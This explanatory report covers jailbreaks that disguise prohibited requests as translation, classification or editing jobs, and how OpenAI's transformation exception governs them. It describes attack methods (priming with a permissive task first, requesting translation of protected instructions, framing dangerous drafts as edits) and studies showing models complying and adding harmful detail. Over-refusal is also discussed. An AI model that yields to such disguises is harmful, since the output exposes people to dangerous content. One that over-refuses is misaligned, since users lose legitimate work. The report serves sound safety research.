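# Priming attacks that disguise prohibited requests as translation or classification tasks

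## What is a priming attack that uses a translation or classification task?

A priming attack that uses a translation or classification task is a way of getting a language model to write text it would normally refuse to write, by presenting the request as a routine job on a piece of text. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of their everyday use consists of transformation tasks, in which the user supplies text to be translated, shortened, reformatted or sorted into a category. The companies that develop these models also prohibit them from producing certain text, called disallowed content. A disguised request is a request for disallowed content presented as a transformation task. Disguised requests are a type of jailbreak, which is any input that gets a model to break its safety rules.

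These attacks are hard to defend against because legitimate translation and classification tasks are so common and often involve unpleasant material. For example, *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a content moderation protocol in which a model labels conversations under a content policy, with instructions always to return a classification and never to refuse. The model gives one yes-or-no score for intent and another for content, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and a justification of under 200 characters. Markers enclose the conversation so that the model treats it as material to label and ignores any attempt inside it to change the model's role. A model that declined to process abusive conversations would be useless for this work, so the instruction never to refuse is sensible here, though it might look suspicious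 elsewhere.

### How a language model continues text

Underneath the chat window, a language model predicts what comes next in a text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain how developers get from there to an assistant. In the first phase, pre-training, the developer gives the model the opening of some document (a news article, say, or a piece of code) and adjusts the model until it predicts the continuation well. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one:

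P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

A chat is a special case of this. The developer formats the conversation as a script between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's next lines. Everything already in the script influences those lines, including the developer's instructions, the user's message, any document the user has pasted, and the assistant's own earlier replies. Priming is this influence of earlier text on what the model does next, and a priming attack deliberately uses it to make a model produce output it would otherwise refuse to give.

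Priming itself is harmless and easy to observe. English has two patterns for describing a gift, "the woman gave the man the book" and "the woman gave the book to the man". In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven models a complete sentence and the start of a second one, then recorded how the models finished it. After a sentence in one of the two patterns, the models used that pattern more often than they did after a different kind of sentence or no sentence at all. The effect was stronger when the second sentence mentioned a person from the first. All seven were base models, which have only been pre-trained, so the effect does not depend on training to follow users' instructions. The experiment shows that earlier text affects the form of later text, but it does not show whether earlier text can also make a model stop refusing a request.

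### Refusal training and safety filters

Pre-training alone gives a model little tendency to decline requests. Developers add that tendency in a second phase, post-training, which Marks and colleagues describe as reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and downweighting harmful ones. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. Traditionally, it teaches the model to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend.

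OpenAI researchers have criticised this boundary as brittle. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts for the same technical information about igniting pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded more openly malicious. Beginning with GPT-5, OpenAI scores an answer for safety and for helpfulness, each between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two, so a plainly unsafe answer scores 0 however helpful it is. The change is meant to shift attention from the user's wording to the model's output.

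The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. It counts safeguards inside the model as a first line of defence and external safeguards as a second. A safety filter is an external safeguard, a separate system that checks a model's inputs, outputs or both and can block them. The developer xAI lists similar layers in a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025): training to decline harmful requests, high-priority instructions that contain the basic refusal policy, and filters on inputs or outputs for queries about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

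A filter's position limits what it can catch. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers. An output filter checks the answer by itself. An exchange filter checks the answer together with the message that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange filter built by Anthropic that assesses the prompt first, then the reply in batches of tokens while the model is still writing. The filter's position matters especially for translation and classification because the same reply can be innocent after one message and a breach of policy after another.

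### Other meanings of "priming attack"

The term "priming attack" refers to several techniques. *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) uses it for planting the start of the model's own answer, which is possible only where the user controls that part of the text. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) calls the same technique prefilling and reports that current open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remain vulnerable to it. In *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the priming comes from earlier dialogue, which steers the model's later answers. *Intrinsic Model Weaknesses* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) models its attack on the "priming effect" in psychology, in which one stimulus influences a person's response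 to the next.

From here on, this report uses "priming" more narrowly to mean priming through the framing of a task. The attacker doesn't write any of the model's answer or need a long conversation. The framing makes a translation or a label the natural continuation and, the attacker hopes, makes a refusal less natural. All of these techniques work because a model's next words depend on the words before them, but they differ in what a defender can do about them. A company loses very little by preventing users from writing the start of the assistant's reply, but it can hardly stop accepting translation jobs.

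### The bakery's secret cake

In an invented example, a bakery's website has an assistant built on a language model. The bakery has put the recipe for its most famous cake into the assistant's instructions so that the assistant can answer questions about allergies, but has told it never to reveal the recipe. The text of the recipe is the disallowed content, and the bakery is the developer.

Suppose a bakery's assistant has the recipe for the house cake in its instructions. A customer pastes in her grandmother's plum cake recipe, which is in Polish, and asks for an English translation. A clerk pastes in old recipe cards one at a time and asks the assistant to label each "secret" or "public". A competitor who wants the house cake recipe has already asked for it directly and been refused. He now asks the assistant to translate the recipe without pasting it in, or to label a text he hasn't supplied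 and show the text next to the label. The assistant can complete either task only by writing out the recipe from its instructions.

Suppose the bakery tries to protect itself with a filter that blocks any message or reply containing the word "recipe". The word then acts as a triggering cue, which in real systems is a word or phrase that sounds overtly harmful and prompts a refusal whatever the user's purpose.

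| User | What goes in | What should come out | What the word filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Her own recipe, in Polish | The same recipe, in English | Blocks it, because her message contains "recipe" |
| Clerk | A recipe card | One word, "secret" or "public" | Blocks it, because the card has "Recipe" at the top |
| Competitor | A job with no recipe attached | A refusal | Lets it through if he writes "method" and the reply lists only ingredients and steps |

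The filter gets all three wrong. Blocking the customer and the clerk is over-refusal (refusing or blocking a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one), and the bakery installed the filter to stop people like the competitor, whom it lets through. A longer list of banned words will not fix this. If the bakery adds "flour" and "oven", the filter will probably catch the competitor, but it will also block anyone who asks whether the rye bread contains wheat flour.

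The three cases differ in where the recipe comes from. The customer supplies a recipe and receives it in another language. The clerk supplies a recipe and receives a single word. The competitor receives a recipe without supplying one. An input filter checks only the request. An output filter checks only the response, where the customer and the competitor look alike because both receive a list of ingredients and some baking instructions. An exchange filter can compare the request with the response, but it still needs a way to recognise a recipe without relying on the word.

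Knowing exactly where the text came from would not always settle whether the assistant should help. The competitor might get a stolen copy of the secret recipe in a language he cannot read and paste it in for translation. The assistant would disclose nothing he didn't already have, but it would make the stolen copy usable. Whether it should do so is a question of policy. OpenAI has a published rule for such cases, the transformation exception, which lets a model transform some disallowed content when the user has supplied it.

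### Counting successes

To learn how often an attack works, researchers try it many times and count. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced disallowed content. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases, or another language model. Many studies also allow several tries for each request and count the request as a success if any one of them works. With n requests, at most K tries each, and a judge J that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rate is then

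ASR = (number of requests for which J = 1 on at least one of the K tries) / n

Both J and K can change the result greatly, and J is especially troublesome for transformation tasks. If the assistant responds to the competitor's message by translating the message itself, he gets a sentence of French and no recipe. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases will find none and record a success.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) put 50 harmful requests to three open-weight models in languages that are scarce in training data. A judge that checked for refusal phrases gave the method a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight attacks in the study. A judge built on another language model, which checked for refusal and also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, gave it 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. The researchers then read the 50 final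 replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, though nobody had asked for a translation. The model had most likely treated the foreign-language text as a translation task. Two of the three models date from 2023 and all are small, so neither percentage is much of a guide to the systems of late 2026, but any study that counts the absence of a refusal as a success is open to the same mistake.

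More tries make at least one success more likely. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A method that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2, another of their three models, each of the 50 requests 100 times with no disguise. Every request succeeded according to the judge that looked for refusal phrases, and half did according to the language-model judge, though some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. A high success rate for a disguised request therefore means little without the rate for the same request, undisguised, over the same number of tries.

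In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken careless comparisons of such rates to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. That study would not be valid evidence for the new treatment. The researchers argue that similar mismatches are common in work on jailbreaks, including in widely cited papers.

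## Why may a model translate or classify text that it would refuse to write?

Some jobs require people to work with offensive text that already exists. A court hearing a case about a threatening letter needs it in a language the judge reads, and a translator who softened the threat would be failing the court. Content moderators read abuse in order to remove it, and data annotators label thousands of examples to help train software to recognise it. Reporters and researchers who follow extremist movements work with leaflets they would never write themselves.

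Dedicated tools exist for some of this work. OpenAI's documentation page *Moderation* describes a free service that detects harmful content in text and images, so that a company can filter posts, send doubtful ones to a reviewer or act against an account. But courts that need a translation, and companies that label content under their own policies, often use a general-purpose model that has been through refusal training. Its developer has to decide how the model should handle text it would refuse to write.

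OpenAI has published its decision in the Model Spec, a document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Other developers around the world have begun to publish similar documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI has published several versions of the Model Spec, and the rule on transformation tasks is much narrower in the second than in the first.

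### From "never refuse" to "limited requests"

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, dated 8 May 2024, exempted transformation tasks from its rules on illegal activity, weapons, copyright, privacy and explicit material. Under this exemption, the assistant should "never refuse" to transform or analyse content that the user had supplied, as long as the result did not add significant new information. The user had to supply the content itself, in a message or an uploaded file, and not just a link or the name of a book.

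Read literally, the exception set aside even the rule against instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the model should have translated such instructions for anyone who pasted them in. OpenAI also did not explain how much new information would count as "significant". The draft had little direct effect at the time. OpenAI intended it as guidance for the researchers and labellers who prepare training data, but had not yet used it in that form.

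OpenAI rewrote the exception nine months later, in the *Model Spec* published on 12 February 2025. Under this version, the assistant should comply with "limited requests" to transform supplied content, and only if that content is restricted or sensitive. The exception does not cover a third class, prohibited content. Mowshowitz, in the outside commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, likewise summarises the rule as allowing the model to transform restricted content but not prohibited content, even when the user provides it.

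| Class | Examples | May the model write it unprompted by a source text? | May the model transform a copy the user supplies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors (the only member of the class) | Never | Never |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for dangerous or illicit activities; sensitive personal data | No, whatever the context | Yes, within conditions |
| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore, hateful or extremist material | Only in a suitable context, such as history, news or medicine | Yes, within conditions |

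The middle row matters most for disguised requests. OpenAI makes no exception for restricted content requested for historical or educational purposes. Its policy allows such content only in transformation tasks, so these are the obvious tasks for someone seeking it to imitate.

The 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) repeats the February wording of the exception and changes only its level of authority. Every rule has such a level, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the top level from "Platform" to "Root" in September 2025 and placed it above its own system messages. The exception is at that level, so neither a user nor a company building on the model can relax its conditions.

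OpenAI has revised the document three times since. Its release notes for December 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to the exception. The third revision, on 29 October 2026, was larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure based on five underlying values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value covers both firm safety boundaries and the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and that a new subsection covers how a model should use context to understand people's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. That judgement is about the whole document and doesn't establish whether the wording of the exception changed. The conditions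 discussed below are those of October 2025, so anyone who needs the current rule will need to check the latest text.

A model's behavior can also differ from its written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the present. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and it cannot cover every situation users bring.

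### Does the reply add disallowed information?

Under OpenAI's October 2025 rule, the model should output only material drawn from the user's input. It should not add new disallowed content or refine dangerous details. It should not create or infer missing parts of a disallowed text, or clarify or correct instructions intended for harmful or illicit activities. It also may not use a title, reference or web address to find the text.

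OpenAI does not put the central condition in symbols, but it is easy to do. Let x be the text the user supplies, y the model's reply, and D the disallowed information that a text contains. The reply passes if

D(y) ⊆ D(x)

In words, every piece of disallowed information in the reply was already in the supplied text.

In the bakery example, the clerk's one-word label passes because it contains no disallowed information. The competitor supplies no recipe, so a reply that gives him the house recipe in French fails. Supplying the recipe's title would not change that.

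This also explains how the exception fits with another rule in the same document, which treats disallowed content written backwards, in cipher or in another language as equivalent to the plain version. That rule still allows a model to translate such content when the user supplies it, because the rule concerns the form of the text and the exception concerns its source. An assistant that reveals the house recipe from its instructions has leaked it whether it writes in French or English, but it leaks nothing by translating a recipe that the user pasted in.

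The test is less mechanical than the symbols make it look. Suppose the competitor writes five guesses at the recipe and asks the assistant to label each one "right" or "wrong". The labels give him information that his guesses didn't contain, namely which of them to trust, even though the reply includes no ingredients or baking instructions. D therefore has to count information, because a program that only looks for recipe-like sentences would let this reply through. A person or a model also has to recognise which information is disallowed.

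### Gaps and mistakes in the source

Suppose the competitor has a stolen copy of the recipe, in Polish, with a smudge over the quantity of butter. A language model translating it may well fill the gap with a plausible figure unless something stops it, and an assistant with the recipe in its instructions could fill it correctly. OpenAI's rule forbids this, and the reason to forbid it is that the competitor does not have that part of the text. A human translator would write "illegible" and carry on, and a model can do the same.

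Mistakes in the source text are harder to handle. Suppose the stolen copy of a recipe gives an oven temperature of 80 degrees when the real one is 180. A conscientious translator would query the number. In its May 2024 draft, OpenAI recommended something similar for ordinary text, saying that the assistant should change only what it was asked to change, but that in a live chat it might tell the user that a correction seemed warranted. With disallowed content, that note could be the most valuable part of the reply, because it would make a faulty recipe work.

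The later rule forbids correcting harmful instructions but permits improving the grammar of supplied text. A model can usually improve the grammar without correcting the instructions, but restoring a missing "not" does both, because it reverses what the sentence tells the reader to do. Translation raises the same difficulty even when the source has no errors, because a phrase with two possible meanings in Polish may have to take one of them in English. If the translator knows from elsewhere which meaning is right, choosing it adds information. No translation of any length is likely to satisfy D(y) ⊆ D(x) perfectly, so whoever applies the test has to decide which additions matter, as a corrected temperature in a recipe does and an extra comma does not.

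OpenAI states that there is no "good cause" exception, and that the assistant should not supply new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate. The transformation exception allows the assistant to translate an extremist leaflet for a scholar, but it does not cover reconstructing the leaflet's lost second page.

This is a little hard to reconcile with the document's treatment of sensitive content elsewhere, where OpenAI approves of quoting a short line of extremist propaganda for a user who wants to learn why such language is harmful. The most natural explanation is that a clearly marked quotation in an educational setting was never disallowed and so needs no exception, but OpenAI does not quite say that. This matters to researchers and teachers because context can make sensitive content acceptable but a good cause cannot, and they would have to know which one their purpose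 counts as.

### The argument from access

OpenAI makes the exception because a user who already has a text gains little when a model transforms it, so the added risk is minimal. It adds that plenty of other tools can encode, format, spell-check or translate a text without advanced AI, and notes that people have legitimate uses for these tasks, including content moderation and annotation.

Refusing has a downside on this view, and in OpenAI's worked examples it counts as a violation. In one, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it. The model should simply translate the question. In the other, a user uploads an alumni directory and wants a table of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should produce the table, even though, elsewhere in the same document, it should refuse to gather the home addresses and Social Security numbers of a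 company's employees. The alumni user has already supplied the personal data rather than asking the model to find it, as the user in the employee case does.

The phrase for tourists and the school directory are both clear-cut examples, so they give a model little help in deciding how to handle a leaflet or a set of dangerous instructions. Mowshowitz criticises many of the examples that OpenAI added in October 2026 because their answers are never in doubt, and the same criticism applies to these two older ones.

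The argument from access compares what the user can do with the model's reply to what he could do without it. It is strongest when he can already read the text and has other software available, and weaker for some of the tasks that the exception covers. OpenAI's list of things that other tools can do omits summarising, paraphrasing and classifying, all of which the exception permits. A summary that picks the ten useful lines out of a 400-page manual easily passes the test of added information, because everything in it was already in the manual, but it may save the reader several days. Even the alumni table saves some effort, since a column of phone numbers is easier to call through than a directory with photographs and class notes.

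So the test concerns the information in a text, while the argument behind it concerns what people can do with that text. They lead to the same conclusion when the user could have used the text anyway, but in at least two common situations the user could not have, or somebody else benefits.

### When the user cannot read the text

The competitor cannot read his stolen Polish copy, so a faithful translation would help him a great deal even though it would add no information to the text. If the bakery adopted OpenAI's rule, the assistant should translate the copy, at least when nothing in the conversation reveals the theft. OpenAI instructs the model to assume that users have the rights to what they supply, because its terms of use forbid users from violating other people's rights.

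The only part of the argument from access that still applies here is that the user could use a free translation program instead. This point is weaker the more the model outperforms the program. The difference is small for a page of printed Polish, but it may be large for faded handwriting, a regional dialect or a technical text full of abbreviations, and then the user cannot easily get the same result elsewhere. The point was more persuasive when models were only slightly better than the alternatives, and it weakens as models improve faster than the alternatives do.

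Refusal is not obviously better, however. If the assistant translated every cake recipe except the genuine one, the competitor would learn from the refusal that his copy was real. To prevent this, the assistant would have to refuse recipes in general, including the customer's recipe for her grandmother's plum cake. A bakery might reasonably decide that translating a stolen copy is the smaller loss. A developer worried about weapons instructions might not, because a single success would do far more harm. The same argument about access can therefore support a broad exception for one kind of content and a narrow one for another, whereas OpenAI applies the same conditions to everything in the restricted class.

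### When the translation is for somebody else

A user who has written a recruitment leaflet for a violent group wants it translated for people who can't read the original. OpenAI's argument is about what the user gains, and this user gains no knowledge because he can already read the leaflet. Any harm will come through the new readers.

Extremist material belongs to the sensitive class, so the exception covers a leaflet that the user supplies. It would be hard to withdraw the exception merely because the translation will reach new readers, since a newspaper that translates the leaflet also brings it to new readers. The newspaper surrounds the translation with reporting, but the model may never see that reporting, and the newspaper's request could be word for word the same as one from someone who wants to spread the leaflet's message.

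A user's stated purpose can change whether the model should translate a text. The exception overrides only the policies on restricted and sensitive content. Under a separate OpenAI policy, the model should refuse a user who indicates illicit intent, even if it would have given the same information in another context. The exception therefore no longer applies once a user says he needs the leaflet to recruit fighters. It would still apply if he kept that purpose to himself, and the model isn't supposed to question him about his intentions to decide whether to help. In its 2026 account of the document, OpenAI accepts that a model rarely knows a user's intent, what will happen to its output, or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. A later section covers the dispute over how much a safeguard should rely on intent.

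For that reason the company also relies on the system around the model, which may block particular requests, monitor for unusual activity or respond to reports of unauthorised content. Monitoring works better here than judging a single reply, because a single request to translate a leaflet could come from a newspaper, a court or a recruiter. An account that does nothing but translate that leaflet into thirty languages in an afternoon is more likely to belong to a recruiter, though a large moderation team might produce a similar pattern.

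### When a "translation" does something

OpenAI limits the exception to information, so the assistant should not carry out a prohibited action just because a user describes it as a translation of something they supplied. This limit matters because many models can now operate other software as well as write replies.

Suppose the bakery's assistant can also enter orders. The competitor pastes in the sentence "Cancel all of tomorrow's deliveries" and asks the assistant to translate it into a command for the order system. If the assistant writes the command in the chat window, he gets a line of text he may have no way to use. If it enters the command, the bakery's customers don't get their deliveries. The argument from access applies only to the first case, because he already had the sentence but not control of the order system.

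The distinction between translating a command and carrying it out blurs when software reads the reply. Some companies feed a model's output directly into an application, and OpenAI notes that the assistant then cannot determine how its messages relate to what an end user does or sees. If a model translates a command to cancel deliveries, an order system may run the command and cancel them, even though the model was asked only for a translation. The company that connected the two programs can prevent this better than the model can, for example by letting the order system accept cancellations only from staff.

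Supplied text can also contain instructions. By default, OpenAI gives quoted text no authority over the model, so the model should work on the text without obeying it. In one OpenAI example, a spam classifier should still label a comment promoting a cryptocurrency as spam, even though the comment includes a claim, addressed to language models, that it is definitely not spam. Likewise, if the grandmother's plum cake recipe contained a Polish instruction to reveal the house recipe, the assistant should translate that instruction into English for the customer without revealing the house recipe.

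## Does the same text meet fewer refusals when the job changes?

OpenAI's rule treats translating, summarising and classifying a supplied text alike, so a model that followed it would handle a given text in much the same way whichever of these jobs the user asked for. Researchers can test this by keeping the text fixed and changing only the instruction. *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first systematic measurement of this kind. Its first version was posted in December 2023, before OpenAI had published any version of its rule. The tests mainly used two chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These models are very old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are dated, though more recent studies have only partly replaced them.

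### One document, seven jobs

The researchers first needed text that the models would normally refuse to write. They used an automated attack to make Llama 2 7B and another small model, Vicuna, answer 520 harmful requests from an existing test set, on subjects such as tax fraud. After discarding answers that were in other languages or mostly repetitive, they had 6,985 documents. They gave each document to the two Llama models once with each of seven ordinary instructions and once with no instruction. They measured the task process rate, which is the share of sensitive documents on which a model does the requested job instead of refusing.

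| Job | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise in three sentences | 26.01% | 28.52% |
| Judge the sentiment | 18.87% | 19.73% |
| Restore the capital letters | 16.05% | 21.98% |
| Answer a question about the text | 12.77% | 11.27% |
| Choose a topic from a list | 12.68% | 16.55% |
| No instruction | 11.64% | 11.20% |
| Write the next sentence | 8.69% | 15.65% |
| Translate from English to Chinese | 7.67% | 10.45% |

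The smaller model summarised about 1,820 of the documents and translated about 540. Both models refused translation more than any other job, even though these attacks are known for disguising requests as translation. The smaller model responded more often to a bare document than to the same document with a request to translate it. Even summarisation, the job refused least, was refused about three times in four.

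The 6,985 documents came from only 520 requests, so many of them resemble one another. To check whether a few common subjects explained the result, Fu and colleagues picked 1,000 documents on varied topics. The smaller model summarised 31.60% of these and translated 10.10%. They also used an automatic toxicity score to compare the 1,000 most harmful documents with the 1,000 least harmful. The model summarised 17.40% of the most harmful documents and translated 2.30%, compared with 39.00% and 19.00% of the least harmful. The models complied less often when a text was more harmful, but the job also made a large difference. The pattern was similar across five wordings of each instruction.

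Fu and colleagues left out Vicuna and two other models because these models did nearly every job on nearly every document. A model's refusal rates can differ between jobs only if it refuses some requests.

A high task process rate isn't necessarily a fault. Fu and colleagues read it as a sign of weak safety training, but under OpenAI's later exception, a model should translate many of these documents when a user supplies them. Llama 2 predates that exception and came from a different developer, so the exception can't settle how Llama 2 should have responded. But interpreting any model's refusal rate requires a separate judgment about how often it should refuse.

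### When another job comes first

The same study also measured priming, in which the model first does a job it refuses less often and then gets the target job on the same document. With priming, Llama 2 7B translated 29.23% of the full set, up from 7.67%, and judged the sentiment of 75.18%, up from 18.87%.

Fu and colleagues describe the larger model's results as essentially identical. The rates for these two jobs also rose, but by much less. Translation went from 10.45% to 15.66% and sentiment analysis from 19.73% to 40.09%, while the rates for two other jobs fell slightly.

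The jump in sentiment analysis is also hard to interpret. On a separate set of 1,000 long documents, the researchers tried putting each of the eight conditions first. The later translation rate varied from 8.60% to 32.80% depending on what came first, which is consistent with permissive jobs making the model less likely to refuse later ones. The sentiment rate rose from 34.90% to between 66.30% and 76.50% whichever of the other seven conditions came first, including translation, which the model had nearly always refused. A permissive first job therefore can't explain most of that rise. Perhaps the model, having already responded to the document once, gave a short verdict such as "negative" without repeating its objections, but Fu and colleagues did not test this.

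Earlier refusals can have the opposite effect. When translation came first, the rate for answering a question about the document fell from 30.40% to 18.40%, and the rate with no instruction fell from 32.10% to 13.80%.

Google's Gemini Pro is the only larger model in the study with published counts. Given 100 documents in a single long chat, it summarised 28 and translated 4, which Fu and colleagues present in the main text as confirmation of the gap between the two tasks. In an appendix, they report that when each document had a fresh chat, Gemini summarised 42 and translated 39, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in the long chat may have arisen largely because each refusal made the next more likely, so it is weak evidence that translation itself led to more refusals.

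### Why a label does less harm than a summary

The task process rate counts a completed label and a completed summary equally, although they reveal very different amounts of the document. If the document were the bakery's secret recipe, a sentiment label such as "positive" wouldn't help the competitor bake anything. A three-sentence summary might give him the ingredients and the oven temperature, and a translation would give him the whole recipe. The rise in translation to 29.23% is therefore more worrying than the much bigger rise in sentiment analysis, at least when the sentiment reply is only a label. A later section covers classification tasks that produce more than a label.

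Fu and colleagues used an automatic classifier to score the replies for harmfulness. Summaries, translations and texts with restored capital letters scored high because they keep much of the original, while sentiment labels scored low. The researchers had assumed that models would refuse the high-scoring jobs more often. Translation fitted that assumption, but summarising and restoring capitals were among the jobs that the models refused least. Llama 2's refusals were therefore a poor guide to how much harmful material a reply would contain. A later section discusses possible reasons, including what refusal training covered.

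### Newer models and a different order

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a modern version. They combined 1,357 harmful texts, on subjects including hate, self-harm and violence, with nine ordinary tasks and gave every combination to nine models. The oldest was Llama 2 7B and the newest were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average across the models, OpenAI's moderation service flagged as harmful 51.2% of replies to translation requests, 40.0% of replies to summarisation requests and 31.9% of replies to requests to polish the text. For the open-weight model Qwen3, it flagged 95.6% of replies to translation requests.

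Translation, the most refused job in 2023, now comes out as the most harmful. But the two studies did not measure the same thing. Let p be the chance that a model does the job, and q the chance that the moderation service flags the finished work. If the service rarely flags a refusal, then

harmful reply rate ≈ p × q

Fu and colleagues estimated p, how often a model does the job, whereas Chu and colleagues estimated pq, how often it does the job and the service flags the result as harmful. The flagged share of completed jobs, q, is probably higher for translation, because a faithful translation of an abusive text is still abusive, while a summary can describe the text in neutral language. If a model did both jobs 60% of the time, and the service flagged 85% of its translations and 67% of its summaries, the harmful reply rates would be 51% and 40%. Those are almost exactly the averages that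 Chu and colleagues report, even though this model would refuse both jobs equally often.

Nobody appears to have repeated the original refusal comparison on current models. Chu and colleagues include no classification task, so the difference in refusals between labelling a text and translating it has been found only in models from 2023.

The study by Chu and colleagues gives useful evidence about whether newer models are more cautious with supplied text. The harmful reply rate averaged 21.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and 35.5% for GPT-5.2 across all nine tasks. The researchers treat this as a decline in safety, holding models to a professional code for translators that requires refusing material that could harm the public interest. OpenAI had meanwhile adopted a policy of transforming much of this material on request, so part of the rise could be intended. But the policy doesn't allow a model to add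 disallowed content of its own, so it doesn't justify the rise from 12.0% to 35.4% when the instruction was to complement and extend the harmful text.

A smaller experiment in the same study kept the text and the job fixed. Six older models translated 94 hateful texts, and human annotators labelled the results. When simply asked to translate, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a harmful reply every time. With an added instruction to check first whether the text was safe, its rate of harmful replies fell to 27.7%, and the other five models' rates were below 5%. The models could evidently recognise much of this material as harmful, but did not always act on that when asked only to translate.

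### Drafts that need editing

Unlike translation, editing often adds something to the text. In *HarDBench*, Kim, Han and Chang (2026) tested eight models on incomplete drafts about explosives, drugs, weapons and cyberattacks. They used 400 drafts to compare three kinds of prompt: a direct request for the dangerous information, an incomplete draft with no instructions, and the draft presented as an editing job, with a request to improve it and fill it out. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success.

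| Model | Direct request | Draft alone | Draft as an editing job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.75% | 30.25% | 80.50% |
| GPT-4o | 17.75% | 23.50% | 96.75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.50% | 11.00% | 86.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.25% | 17.75% | 87.50% |

All eight models had attack success rates above 80% in the editing condition. The draft alone was not enough to cause this, since for five of the eight it succeeded less often than the direct request. But the comparison does not isolate refusals, because the editing instructions asked for detail that the draft lacked. They gave the model a reason to write more as well as a professional-sounding reason to comply. A model that replied to the bare draft with a brief comment would score below 5 without refusing.

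These replies fail the last section's condition, D(y) ⊆ D(x), because they contain disallowed information that the supplied text did not. Kim and colleagues measured something close to this by counting how often a reply was more harmful than the draft it started from. With the editing instructions, the share ranged from 84.75% for Mistral 7B to 99.49% for Qwen3 8B. The study is therefore strong evidence about models completing dangerous text for a user, but much weaker evidence about models translating already complete text.

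Kim and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores by showing people pairs of replies to the same prompt, one scored 5 and one scored lower, and asking which posed the more serious threat. The people agreed with GPT-4o 95.6% of the time. This supports the ranking of the replies, but it does not show that the instructions in a reply scored 5 would work.

The researchers also tried to fix the weakness through training. Training Qwen3 8B to refuse direct harmful requests barely helped, and the attack still succeeded on 98.50% of editing jobs. Training models to refuse harmful drafts and edit harmless ones worked better, though unevenly. The attack's success rate fell to 5.25% for Llama 3 8B but only to 49.75% for Qwen3. Both models lost less than 2% on general writing tests. Without the harmless drafts, several models became much worse at ordinary writing, a form of over-refusal that is especially damaging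 in a product people use to edit documents.

### More refusals or better judgement?

When a change of instruction changes the refusal rate, the model may have become better at telling harmful requests from safe ones, or it may simply refuse more or less of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Then

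d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means the model separates unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower c means it refuses more readily. For example, a model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2.56. If a new instruction raises those rates to 96% and 21%, d′ is still about 2.56. The model catches more harmful requests only because it refuses more readily overall, so it also refuses more safe ones.

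Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. One of their eight families of prompts told the model to treat harmful text as material to classify or transform. Others told it to answer directly, to refuse or to ask for clarification. Every one of the 13 models refused more readily when told to refuse (average c of 0.302) than when told to answer directly (0.553). The family of prompt affected c much more than d′, which differed widely between models but only slightly and inconsistently between prompts.

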